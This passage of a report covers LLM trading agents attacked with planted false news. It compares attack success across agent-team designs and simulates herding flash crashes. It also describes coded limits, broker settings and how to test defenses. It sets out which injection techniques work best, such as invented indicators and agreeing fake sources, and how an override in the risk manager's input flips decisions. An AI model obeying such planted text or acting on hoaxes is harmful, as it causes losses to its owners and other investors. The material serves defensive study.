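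| Technique | Single agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concrete event | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| Talk of a shift in mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Selected facts, with a command to consider nothing else | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **All five** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

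In every run, the false claim reappeared in the output of at least one agent upstream of the trader. Wang and Saxena attribute the differences between teams to what the trader reads. An aggregator weighs the claim against the other analysts' views and the real indicators, then passes on a hedged summary, and the trader usually doesn't act on the claim. In a debate, two rounds of discussion make it seem that three analysts believe the claim.

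This explanation fits the wording test, in which describing a report as unconfirmed made it much less effective. But the trader in the debate also read the whole record, while the trader in the aggregator setup read one summary. The experiment did not include a debate that ended in a short, hedged summary, which might have done better.

The 9 percent figure also needs caution because Wang and Saxena first compared each team's decisions with the single agent's normal decisions. That comparison could make a team look safer just because it trades less. Scoring each team against its own normal decisions gave 9.5 percent for the aggregator, 31 percent for the chain and 83.5 percent for the debate. However, with no planted text, the aggregator team traded only one of the eight stocks, which is too few to show whether it still acts on true news.

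Wang and Saxena nevertheless put the aggregator's false-positive rate at about zero, but their own argument about wording suggests it is higher. A true report of an arrest, worded exactly like the false one, would reach the trader as the same hedged summary, so the team would presumably act on it just as rarely. An owner who prefers to wait for confirmation may welcome that, but would also need to know that the team will trade once confirmation arrives, which nobody has measured.

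### How debates spread a mistake

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure false consensus and describes two causes. Agents built on the same model can make the same mistake separately. Agents that talk to each other can also drift toward whatever view seems to be winning, which makes that view look stronger to the next agent.

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of discussion by comparing debates among three agents with majority votes among three separate answers. The questions covered common sense, facts and morality, and some of the agents first read a false passage. The researchers kept the number of misled agents the same in each comparison.

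With one misled agent, debate never did significantly better than the plain vote. On the moral questions, debate lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points because the misled agent sometimes persuaded other agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misled agents, debate raised accuracy by up to 24 points, although one of the three models benefited much less than the others.

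That recovery probably depends on what the models already know about the questions, so a team of trading agents that has read a false report about last night's events has less prior knowledge to correct it with.

Other agents also adopted the misled agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62 percent of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17 percent). An owner who keeps a debate should therefore not let the agent that reads social posts speak last.

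Becker and colleagues also tested two simple remedies. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents were misled and then voted, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. A verifier agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, because the other agents had already stated their answers. The warning is worth adding to analysts' prompts, although it might lead a trading team to ignore true news, a risk that these questions could not measure.

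Debate is also expensive. It used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for three separate answers.

### Four arrangements and two model families

Na and colleagues compared four team arrangements on the same five assets and 61 trading days as in the tests described earlier. Each team had one analyst for market data, one for social posts and one for news. The teams ran on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. All the market data dated from after the models were trained.

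The table shows how often fabricated articles changed a decision to the one the attacker wanted when they made up a tenth of the news. In this experiment, the aggregator makes the final decision, with no separate trader after it.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, target sell | GPT-4.1, target buy | Qwen3, target sell | Qwen3, target buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
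| Peer revision | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| Aggregator | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

No arrangement is safe in every column. The majority vote did best in three of the four but worst when the attacker wanted GPT-4.1 to buy, where peer revision did best. Peer revision did worst in both Qwen3 columns, possibly because the analysts copied the false story into their revised reports instead of questioning it. The result in the last column is the least certain because Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, which left few decisions to attack.

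On average, teams still resisted attacks better than a single agent did. Across three kinds of attack that pushed the agents to buy, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 70.2 percent of the time against a single agent and 29.1 to 48.1 percent of the time against the teams. On Qwen3, the rates were 87.9 percent for a single agent and 60.1 to 82.2 percent for the teams.

Adding agents can also make a system less safe. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that in tests of GPT-4o on harmful computer tasks, the harmful-task rate was 4.5 percent for a lone agent, 9.1 percent for specialists working under a central agent, and 15.9 percent for agents in a chain. In a set of web-browsing tasks, however, a team whose agents could all talk to each other did better than the lone agent.

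### When one vote decides

Majority voting among three analysts prevents one deceived analyst from controlling the result only if neither of the other two would already vote for the trade the attacker wants. For example, if an attacker wants a purchase and has deceived the news analyst, the purchase goes through if either of the others already favors buying.

| Market analyst | Social analyst | Deceived news analyst | Result |
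|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Buy | Hold |
| Sell | Hold | Buy | No majority |
| Buy | Hold | Buy | **Buy** |
| Sell | Buy | Buy | **Buy** |

In the last two rows, one honest analyst supplies the second vote. Of the days in the GPT-4.1 experiment when the team would not otherwise have bought, at least one honest analyst voted to buy on 44.6 percent, and fabricated news succeeded on 44.2 percent, almost exactly the share expected from the vote count.

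Deceiving two analysts raised the success rate to 68.7 percent. The rate stayed below 100 percent because an analyst under attack does not always vote the way the attacker wants.

False reports meant to cause a sale failed because the other analysts almost never voted to sell. Even without an attack, the team chose to hold in 293 of 305 decisions (96 percent), so some of its apparent resistance is inactivity. It also lost more than any other team from a sustained campaign. It normally beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points over the quarter, but only matched that strategy when either feed attack pushed for purchases every day.

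An owner could require all three analysts to agree before any trade. One deceived analyst could then no longer cast the deciding vote for a purchase that only one other analyst favored, but it could block any trade, including an urgent sale.

### Different models, similar mistakes

In the vote example, the attacker deceives only one analyst. But if all three read the same false story, they may all vote for the same wrong trade. Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem.

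Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected live daily calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three gave a call on the same stock, they unanimously said buy 97.0 percent of the time in calm markets and 95.6 percent after a fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent voters:

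effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 ÷ 2.92 ≈ 1.03

The majority vote was right 59.9 percent of the time, whereas three independent voters with the same average accuracy would have reached 64.9 percent. Part of this correlation comes from a shared tendency to recommend buying, since three models that always recommend buying are always right or wrong together. The result does not prove that the models would be fooled by the same hoax, but it suggests that an attacker who gets one model to vote for a purchase will usually have a second vote already.

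Shared evidence is a more direct problem for a trading agent. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that three models each judged about 82 percent of questions correctly. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been correct about 91 percent of the time, but it was correct only 82.9 percent of the time. The models often failed together because the search had returned ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so upgrading every analyst to the best available model may make the votes less independent.

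Mixing models can still block some hoaxes. On the fake Eli Lilly post, only Gemini sold regularly, so a vote among DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna would have led to a sale about 24 percent of the time. In the replay of the 2013 AP post described earlier, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held, so the same vote would have led to a sale about 95 percent of the time. Both estimates assume the runs were independent.

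### Instructions for the coordinator

In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an aggregator's instructions could limit the damage. Their teams of agents traded Apple stock in November 2021, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. Separate analysts read social posts, news and company accounts, and reported to one or more aggregators, which the paper calls coordinators. The attacker filled part of the social feed with strongly negative posts but could not alter the other two sources.

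The researchers tracked the damage at each stage with a belief shift:

belief shift = average of (forecast under attack − forecast on clean text)

A negative value means the attack made the forecasts more pessimistic. In these results, 45 percent of the posts the social analyst read were planted.

| Arrangement | Social analyst's shift | Final shift | Change in return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
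| Single agent | None in team | −1.42 | −5.7 |
| One coordinator | −1.20 | −0.54 | −3.6 |
| Two similar coordinators | −1.14 | −0.47 | −2.2 |
| One coordinator for good news, one for bad | −0.98 | −0.56 | −0.1 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping pairs of sources | −1.10 | −0.41 | −1.1 |

In the last two designs, another coordinator combines the results. In the last design, this coordinator is also instructed to favor agreement between pairs and give outliers less weight. The view of the coordinator that paired news with company accounts hardly changed (−0.04), so the final stage received an input that the social posts had barely affected.

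The planted text made every team's final forecast less pessimistic than the single agent's. The differences among the teams are less reliable. Separating good news from bad almost eliminated the loss in return, but the final forecast shifted about as much as it did with one ordinary coordinator. With so few trading days, the timing of one or two trades could explain the better return.

Repeating the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave a clearer ranking at the same level of attack. The final shift was −0.78 with one coordinator, −0.92 with two similar ones, −0.33 with the split between good and bad news, and −0.34 with overlapping pairs. Only the overlapping pairs produced a clearly smaller shift than one coordinator on both models.

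Sua and colleagues also tested the open-source TradingAgents design. The attack shifted its social analyst by −1.26 and its final forecast by only −0.19, but still lowered its return by 2.1 percentage points.

The planted posts were scripted opinions that did not adapt to the team. Vague negative talk was also one of the weaker techniques in Wang and Saxena's tests, so a specific false event might get past these coordinators more easily. Sua and colleagues note that the results could differ in a long market decline, when persistent pessimism may happen to be right.

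### Why the aggregator results seem to conflict

Wang and Saxena found that an aggregator cut the attack success rate to 9 percent, while Na and colleagues recorded rates above 55 percent despite one. Much of this difference comes from where the attack enters. The highest GPT-4.1 rates, 55.7 percent for sales and 61.6 percent for purchases, come from rewriting the market analyst's instructions, which an attacker who can only post text cannot do. On the same model, fabricated news changed 5.6 percent of decisions for sales and 23.6 percent for purchases, or about 14 percent combined, which is not far from Wang and Saxena's 9 percent.

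Wang and Saxena used the looser count of success, which should have raised their 9 percent figure, so the difference in success measures does not explain the remaining gap. A more likely reason is the separate trader in their design, which applies its own trend rule after reading the aggregator's summary. The model also matters, as the much higher Qwen3 figures show. Sua and colleagues measured forecasts and returns instead of a success rate, so their results can support the general idea of damping but not a specific percentage.

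The teams also differed in what their analysts read. Wang and Saxena's three analysts analyzed the same feed in different ways, while the planted posts in the Apple experiment reached only one analyst. An owner who wants analysts to check one another should give them separate feeds and confirm that those feeds do not all repeat the same original report.

An aggregator with a separate trader is the best-supported choice for a team, mainly because it makes the agent slower to act on a single dramatic claim. The evidence does not support adding a debate as a defense.

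### When the last agent is also the safety check

Na and colleagues ran the attacks on individual roles mentioned earlier against a larger team of agents. Analysts reported to two researchers, who argued for and against buying. A trader then proposed an action, and a risk manager enforced the risk rules and made the final decision.

The false override in the risk manager's input moved nearly every eligible decision to the sale or purchase the attacker wanted. Replacing 80 percent of the news with fabricated articles moved only 30.6 percent to a purchase. Nothing could correct the risk manager's decision afterward, whatever the earlier agents had concluded.

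The attack on the risk manager combined access inside the system, an explicit override and control of the last step, so Na and colleagues do not conclude that risk managers are easier to fool than other agents. An intact risk manager may even have protected the team when the trader's objective was reversed, since that attack seldom succeeded, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

An attacker who can only post text needs that text to reach the risk manager's input. It can do so if the software forwards raw articles or lets analyst agents quote them at length. Limiting messages between agents to a fixed form would keep most of it out.

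The owner can also let only the trader propose orders and limit the risk manager to approving, shrinking or rejecting them. If the trader proposes holding 300 Microsoft shares, a deceived risk manager then cannot order a sale instead. It could still approve a bad order or block a good one, so the most important limits should not depend on any agent's judgment.

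## Limiting what the agent may do with an unconfirmed report

Ordinary code can check each of the model's orders before it reaches the broker. Because this code examines the order and not the news, a persuasive report has no effect on it. The code can shrink the order, stop trading after a loss, pause trading during a sudden price move or refer the decision to a person. These controls limit the owner's losses from false reports, though some also reduce profits from true ones.

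### Smaller orders for weaker evidence

The simplest control is a cap on how much the agent may put into one stock, with a lower cap for a less trustworthy report. The level of trust should come from the source checks described earlier and never from the model's own confidence, because a convincing hoax raises that too. An owner can work out each cap from the loss they would accept:

cap = loss the owner accepts if the report is false ÷ expected fall in price

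Suppose an account holds $10,000 of its owner's money and can borrow another $10,000, giving it $20,000 of buying power. A report says that Tarnwick Foods has won a large contract. The stock will rise another 5 percent if the report is true, but fall 10 percent when the truth comes out if it is false. The owner would accept a loss of $400 on a report from one verified outlet and $100 on an anonymous post, so the agent may buy at most $4,000 of the stock in the first case and $1,000 in the second. Without a cap, it would spend about $16,000 if it used 80 percent of its buying power, as the agent in Wang and Saxena's backtest did.

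| Limit on the order | Amount bought | Loss if false | Gain if true | Gain missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $16,000 | $1,600 | $800 | $0 |
| Cap for one verified outlet | $4,000 | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| Cap for an anonymous post | $1,000 | $100 | $50 | $750 |

The caps in this table are illustrative, since Wang and Saxena did not test caps that vary with trust. The actual loss can exceed the planned one if the price falls further than the owner expected.

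At these prices, buying on unconfirmed reports loses money on average when more than a third of them are false, and capping the order size doesn't change that. An owner who knows that most anonymous posts about contracts are false should set the cap for those posts at zero. A small cap makes sense when the owner doesn't know how many are false and wants to limit the loss from a wrong guess.

An attacker can get around a cap on single orders by posting about the same stock several times, so the cap should apply to the whole position. Even with a $1,000 cap on each position, an attacker could get the agent to spend $10,000 by posting about ten different stocks. A second cap, perhaps $2,000, on everything the agent holds because of unconfirmed reports would prevent this.

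Sales need a cap too, because the models in Wang and Saxena's tests nearly always sold the whole position when they sold on an unsourced headline. The code could limit any sale triggered by an unconfirmed report to a quarter of the holding. If the bad news is true, the owner will still hold the rest of the falling stock until the report is confirmed, unless they sell it manually.

### Loss limits, freezes and approval

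A loss limit triggers when the account's value has fallen by more than a set percentage, such as 3 percent, since the start of the day. The code should take its prices from the broker, because a compromised data tool could hide a loss or report a false one. The owner also has to choose between a stop-loss, which sells the position, and a halt, which blocks new orders and leaves the position alone until the owner decides what to do.

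A freeze is triggered by the market rather than the account. Wang and Saxena recommend that code block new orders and cancel most open ones when the price jumps unusually far within a minute, without calling the model first. When they timed TradingAgents in its fastest configuration, it took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision. The Emulex hoax did all its damage in 16 minutes, so an agent that had to consult its model before stopping could take a quarter of a similar crash to decide.

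Approval by a person suits large orders and stocks the agent has never traded, and it can be combined with a cap. In the Tarnwick example, the code could let the agent buy $1,000 of stock based on the anonymous post and ask the owner to approve the other $15,000. The request should expire if the owner doesn't answer. The code that passes orders to the broker must enforce the approval requirement, because a planted command might cause the model to ignore an instruction in its prompt to ask first.

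Human approval is an imperfect check. An owner who reads the same false report may believe it, and someone who has approved a hundred sensible orders may approve the next one without looking. Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's advice automation bias. The agent should therefore ask for approval rarely, and each request should show which source checks the report passed.

Options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price, need a different kind of cap. Wang and Saxena give the example of a trader who sells one option and buys another to limit the possible loss to $400. If planted text persuades the agent to leave out the protective purchase, the possible loss rises to $9,900. A cap on the price paid would not prevent this, so the code must calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position before it sends the order.

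### One headline and hundreds of agents

When many agents sell the same stock at once, which is called herding, they can cause losses that one agent alone would not. Herding can happen even if the agents don't copy one another, because similar models often make the same trade on the same headline.

For the FARSIGHT review, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to measure this. It contains a single stock with a constant true value of $100 and runs for one hour in one-second steps. Each second, the price moves as follows:

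price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ starts at $0.0004 per share and can rise fivefold when prices have been volatile over the past minute. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell when it is above. A steady seller therefore pushes the price down until the value traders are buying as fast as it sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

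For example, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means 200 shares a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell 2.6 percent.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every 240 seconds, with the agents' decisions staggered. It buys or sells with the probabilities that the researchers had measured for GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it always sells all its shares in one order. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with up to 800 agents and counted a fall of at least 5 percent as a flash crash, or sudden collapse in price. In the best-known real flash crash, in May 2010, US stock prices fell about 9 percent and recovered within the hour.

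Ten minutes into the simulation, a fake headline about an SEC investigation appears. Each agent has a 14 in 15 chance of receiving it. In a market without agents, the headline lowers the price by only 0.1 percent.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

The results for the other two models were within 8 percentage points of these. The 200 agents together held 60,000 shares, half as many as the ten-minute seller in the example above. They did more damage because each sold its whole position at once and all the orders arrived within four minutes, faster than the value traders could absorb them.

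In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In such runs, the agents sold 63 percent of their investors' shares for at least 5 percent less than true value.

The researchers also tested two price falls that began with share sales and no headline. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the ten-minute sale of 120,000 shares caused a flash crash in 94 percent of runs, because DeepSeek tends to sell when a losing position falls further. A five-minute sale of 220,000 shares lowered the price by 9.2 percent without agents and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Gemini agents added less to these falls because they sometimes bought after a drop, and Luna agents added nothing because they did not trade on price changes alone.

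### What each control did in the simulation

Wang and Saxena then applied three controls to all 400 agents. The freeze blocked new orders for ten minutes after the price fell by three times its normal variation within 60 seconds. The hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and halted any agent that had lost 3 percent of a full position. The third control required a second source before an agent could act on a headline, and the fake headline had none. The table shows the average deepest fall in price.

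| Controls | Fake headline, any model | Smaller sale, DeepSeek | Smaller sale, Gemini | Larger sale, DeepSeek | Larger sale, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.5–9.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
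| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source fully stopped the headline attack but had no effect when agents were reacting to prices. The check also had to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for half the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. Adding the freeze and the hard limits prevented all of those crashes.

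The hard limits came too late to stop the first wave of headline sales, because no agent had lost money yet. With these limits alone, 6 percent of the headline runs still crashed. The freeze was the most effective single control across all the tests, because the first sharp fall triggered it and it blocked the orders that had not yet reached the market.

Replacing the halt with a stop-loss made the crashes far worse. When each agent automatically sold at a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales triggered still more. The freeze could not help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The simulation probably exaggerates the collapse, because real owners buy at different prices and choose different thresholds, which would spread the sales out. Even so, the chain reaction is a good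 reason not to make every agent sell automatically after the same loss.

If the bad news is true, a halt can leave the owner holding a falling stock. To test this, the researchers lowered the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6 to 11.1 percent below the new value, and their investors ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value. The test covered only a moderate fall to a value that other traders already knew, and an owner who held on through the collapse of a fraudulent company could lose nearly all of the investment.

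The freeze also interrupts normal trading because its threshold is low. With the simulation's level of noise, a fall of less than 25 cents in a $100 stock triggers it, and the agents' own trades can cause that. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents could lose up to 24 minutes of trading an hour. Raising the threshold from three to five times the normal variation cut the halts to 0.2 per hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Combined with the hard limits, this looser freeze still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the market without agents. An owner who trades once a day would hardly notice the halts at either setting.

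### Why the exchange pause did not help

US exchanges already pause trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price may not move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The fake headline did not trigger a pause in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and lowered the allowed range. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price dropped 8.2 percent and their investors lost 4.8 percent of their holdings. The larger sale triggered about two pauses per run, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the resulting fall from 9.2 to 12.9 percent.

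The researchers also replayed the Emulex, AP, Pentagon and Eli Lilly hoaxes in this market. None triggered a trading pause in 1,500 runs, even though the Emulex release led 200 agents to crash the market in 92 percent of runs, whichever of the three models they ran. An owner should therefore not count on the exchange to stop a fall caused by other agents.

### How far the simulation applies to real markets

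The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on assumptions about how they trade. Three changes to those assumptions raised the number but did not remove the danger. When each agent followed its own schedule, deciding every one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13 percent of headline runs and 600 did so in 97 percent. When each agent split its sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, while 400 always did. Giving the agents five different investing styles cut the crash rate for 200 DeepSeek agents to 4 percent, though 400 still crashed the market every time.

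The agents' measured probabilities seem to approximate live decisions reasonably well. In a separate check, Luna made each agent's decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, using the simulated prices at that moment. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the measured probabilities.

The basic market is as thin as the market for a rarely traded stock. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but the comparison overstates the danger because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of stock, while the average Robinhood agent account holds about $1,700. By value, the 1,500 simulated agents equal about 26,000 Robinhood agent accounts, or 18 percent of the money in all such accounts, invested in a single stock. A crash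 caused by retail agents alone looks unlikely for a large company's stock at the end of 2026, but much more plausible for a very small company's.

The simulation also has no other stocks, no market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) and no human investors who panic. Its value traders always know what the stock is worth and never run out of money, so prices recover reliably. In a real crash, buyers may hold back because they can't tell whether the news is true, which would make the fall deeper and the recovery slower.

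All the agents used the same controls, so the results do not cover the case of one careful owner among hundreds of careless ones. That owner's halt would not prevent the crash, but it would keep their agent from selling at the bottom.

### Two systems with limits in code

The research designs whose code Wang and Saxena examined had no such limits outside the model, but two systems that ran in 2026 did. Both traded in paper accounts, which use live market prices but no real money.

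Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal trading agent that started running in August. Its owner decides whether each trading rule can only send a notification, propose an order for approval, or trade on its own. Every order passes through code that caps its value and the number of trades per day. The approval screen shows the price when the rule was triggered, the current price and whether the market is open, so the owner can spot an order that no longer makes sense.

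AllPath also reviews its own trading each night and proposes changes to its strategies, but code prevents it from changing its own permission level. A trading agent that learns from its feeds needs this protection, because planted text could otherwise lead it to remove the limits meant to contain the damage. If the account falls too far from its peak, AllPath's strategy changes need human approval again until the owner resets the system. The account never fell that far during the test, so it is unknown how well this safeguard works.

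Only 12 stock orders went through the approval queue in about seven weeks, and the owner rejected one. Twelve orders are too few to show how well a person catches bad ones. The best evidence on delay comes from six proposed strategy changes, which waited a median of 8.8 hours for an answer and in one case more than three days. Approval therefore suits decisions that can wait until the next day.

The owner also had to find several failures by hand. Four strategies stayed in draft status for days with their stop-losses inactive, though every screen showed them as normal. In another case, the software recorded orders as submitted when the broker had never created them. An owner should check that a limit is active by sending a test order that the limit ought to block.

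Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, built STEWARD, a team of nine agents that traded a $100,000 paper account for 102 trading days with no human approval. It can open positions only in the morning. Code blocks any order that would break these limits:

| What the code checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| One stock | 20% of the account |
| One industry sector | 40% of the account |
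| All investments together | 90% of the account |
| Borrowing | None |
| Purchases after a 3% loss in one day | None |

The code also sizes each purchase so that the account should lose no more than 0.5 percent if the price falls to the stop-loss. On a $100,000 account that is $500, so a stop 5 percent below the purchase price allows a position of at most $10,000. The trust-scaled cap uses the same calculation, except that STEWARD's loss budget does not change with the quality of the news. A risk-manager agent can then reject or shrink an order, but it cannot approve one that the code has blocked.

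Between 22 June and 29 July, a fund of semiconductor stocks fell 24.6 percent while STEWARD lost only 0.3 percent, mostly because its agents had sold their semiconductor stocks in May. Feng and colleagues also tested the coded rules without the agents over the same period, using an account that bought stocks that had recently risen, and it still lost 27 percent. The rules did better over 2015 to 2026, cutting the median maximum drawdown from 37 to 28 percent across 50 random ways of choosing purchases.

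STEWARD and FARSIGHT differ on what to do after a large loss. Every 30 minutes, code in STEWARD checks the account without calling a model, and sells everything if the account has lost 3 percent that day. FARSIGHT proposes halting the agent and keeping the position. The historical test of STEWARD's rules assumed that its sales would not move prices, which is reasonable for one small account. But FARSIGHT's simulation shows what can happen when hundreds of accounts sell together.

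Halting is the better default when a price falls after an unconfirmed report. A hoax often lowers the price for only a few minutes, and automatic selling turns the dip into a permanent loss. A fixed stop-loss would have sold Emulex during the hoax, and the stock had recovered by the close. Selling after a loss is easier to defend when the loss builds over days and the owner has had time to check the news. Halting works best without borrowed money, because a broker can force a sale when a borrower's account falls too far.

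The two systems also differ on sales. AllPath's value caps never block the agent from closing an option position, because Zhang considers it dangerous for a safety check to trap the owner in an investment. A cap on the agent's sales triggered by unconfirmed news carries some of that danger, so it should never block an order the owner places by hand.

### Settings that brokers offer

Brokers mainly limit how much money an agent can reach. At Robinhood, an agent can place trades only in a separate account, so ordinary stock losses can't exceed the amount the customer puts in. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says the agent can still read the balances, positions and transactions in all of the customer's accounts. If a planted command takes control of the agent, the separate account protects the customer's other money but not their privacy.

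According to the same page, the agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to. Approval therefore seems to depend on the customer's instructions to an outside agent, which is a weaker safeguard than a confirmation requirement enforced by the broker. The page lists no maximum order size or daily loss limit. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. This is useful, but the agent places orders with a separate tool, and the page does not mention any requirement to run the simulation first.

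At launch, Robinhood also promised previews of trades "when appropriate" and a way to disable an agent instantly. Its credit card for agents has firmer controls. Customers can require approval for every purchase and set a monthly limit, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. Similar settings for trades would give customers a simple version of the caps and approvals described above.

Interactive Brokers started more cautiously, requiring the client's approval for every order when it connected client accounts to Claude in June 2026 (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*). The broker's *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* also describes an autonomous option, which lets an agent trade without approval for each order. The agent works in a separate section of the account, with a fixed amount of cash and restrictions on what it can trade. Only individual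 accounts without borrowing qualify. In the Tarnwick example, the ban on borrowing alone would halve the buying power to $10,000, and an agent that spent 80 percent of it would lose $800 on the false report instead of $1,600.

### Who must have limits, and who pays

The existing rules on automated trading mostly protect markets and financial firms. Wang and Saxena describe two of them.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What it requires |
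|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule | US broker-dealers with access to a market | Block orders that exceed credit or capital limits set in advance |
| RTS 6, the EU's standards for algorithmic trading | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Check orders before they go out, and be able to cancel every unexecuted order at once |

The US rule is meant to prevent failures like the one at the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, Knight had 212 customer orders to fill, and its faulty software sent over 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, and the SEC brought its first enforcement case under the rule because Knight's controls had not stopped the orders.

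Neither rule requires a check on whether an order is based on a false report. A $16,000 purchase by a customer with $20,000 of buying power is within the customer's limits, so a broker can let it through and still comply with Rule 15c3-5. The EU standards apply to firms, and generally not to an individual who connects an agent to a personal account. The firm that handles the order may have its own duties, but the customer has no duty to build a freeze or a loss limit into the agent.

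Officials began to raise the issue in 2026. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair a letter with 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents at registered brokers, and asked for answers by 31 July. The same month, according to Wang and Saxena, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England warned in a speech that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. Neither the letter nor the speech created a new duty for brokers or customers.

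The customer bears the loss when an agent trades on a false report. Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". Its support team will compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. That may help if the agent ignored an instruction, but an agent told to trade on the news has followed its instructions even when the news is false. Until brokers offer limits on individual trades, customers have to add them in the software that connects the agent to the broker, or keep no more in the account than they can afford to lose.

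## Testing the defended agent

A test of the defended agent has to measure how often planted text still changes its trades and how often the defenses stop it from acting on genuine news. The owner should test a copy of the agent that makes simulated trades and reads a private copy of the feeds, because posting a false report in public to test the agent could itself be market manipulation.

### The test in order

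To set a baseline, the owner first saves the model version, prompt, settings, news and prices, then runs the defended agent on genuine text and records every decision. Wang also stores a hash of each data file, so anyone repeating a test can confirm that the inputs are the same. The defended agent needs its own baseline because a defense that makes it trade less would otherwise appear to resist attacks.

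The next step is to repeat those decisions with no attack and count how many change by chance. Na and colleagues ran 31 of their test configurations three times each on the same 50 asset-days. The attack success rate varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. In a test like theirs, a drop from 24 to 21 percent with a defense in place may be noise.

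The owner then inserts false reports as ordinary headlines, without the warning labels that made one model look immune in an earlier comparison. The reports should cover stocks the agent owns, stocks it plans to buy and stocks it would leave alone. Each false report needs a harmless counterpart of similar length, inserted in the same place. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that their main test had no such counterparts, so it cannot separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of adding a block of text.

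Genuine breaking news comes next, including true reports of arrests, resignations and investigations that resemble the false ones. Each item must appear only after its real publication time. Wang shows the effect of timing with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and shorts after bad. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32 percent per trade, because it could trade at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. With the correct times, it lost 0.067 percent per trade. In a defense test, the same mistake would make each wrongly blocked headline look like a missed profit.

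Wang also tests for such leaks by replacing all prices and news after a chosen day with random ones and checking that the agent's prompts up to that day stay identical. When he chose days on which the agent made a decision, the test caught all 48 leaks he had planted. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

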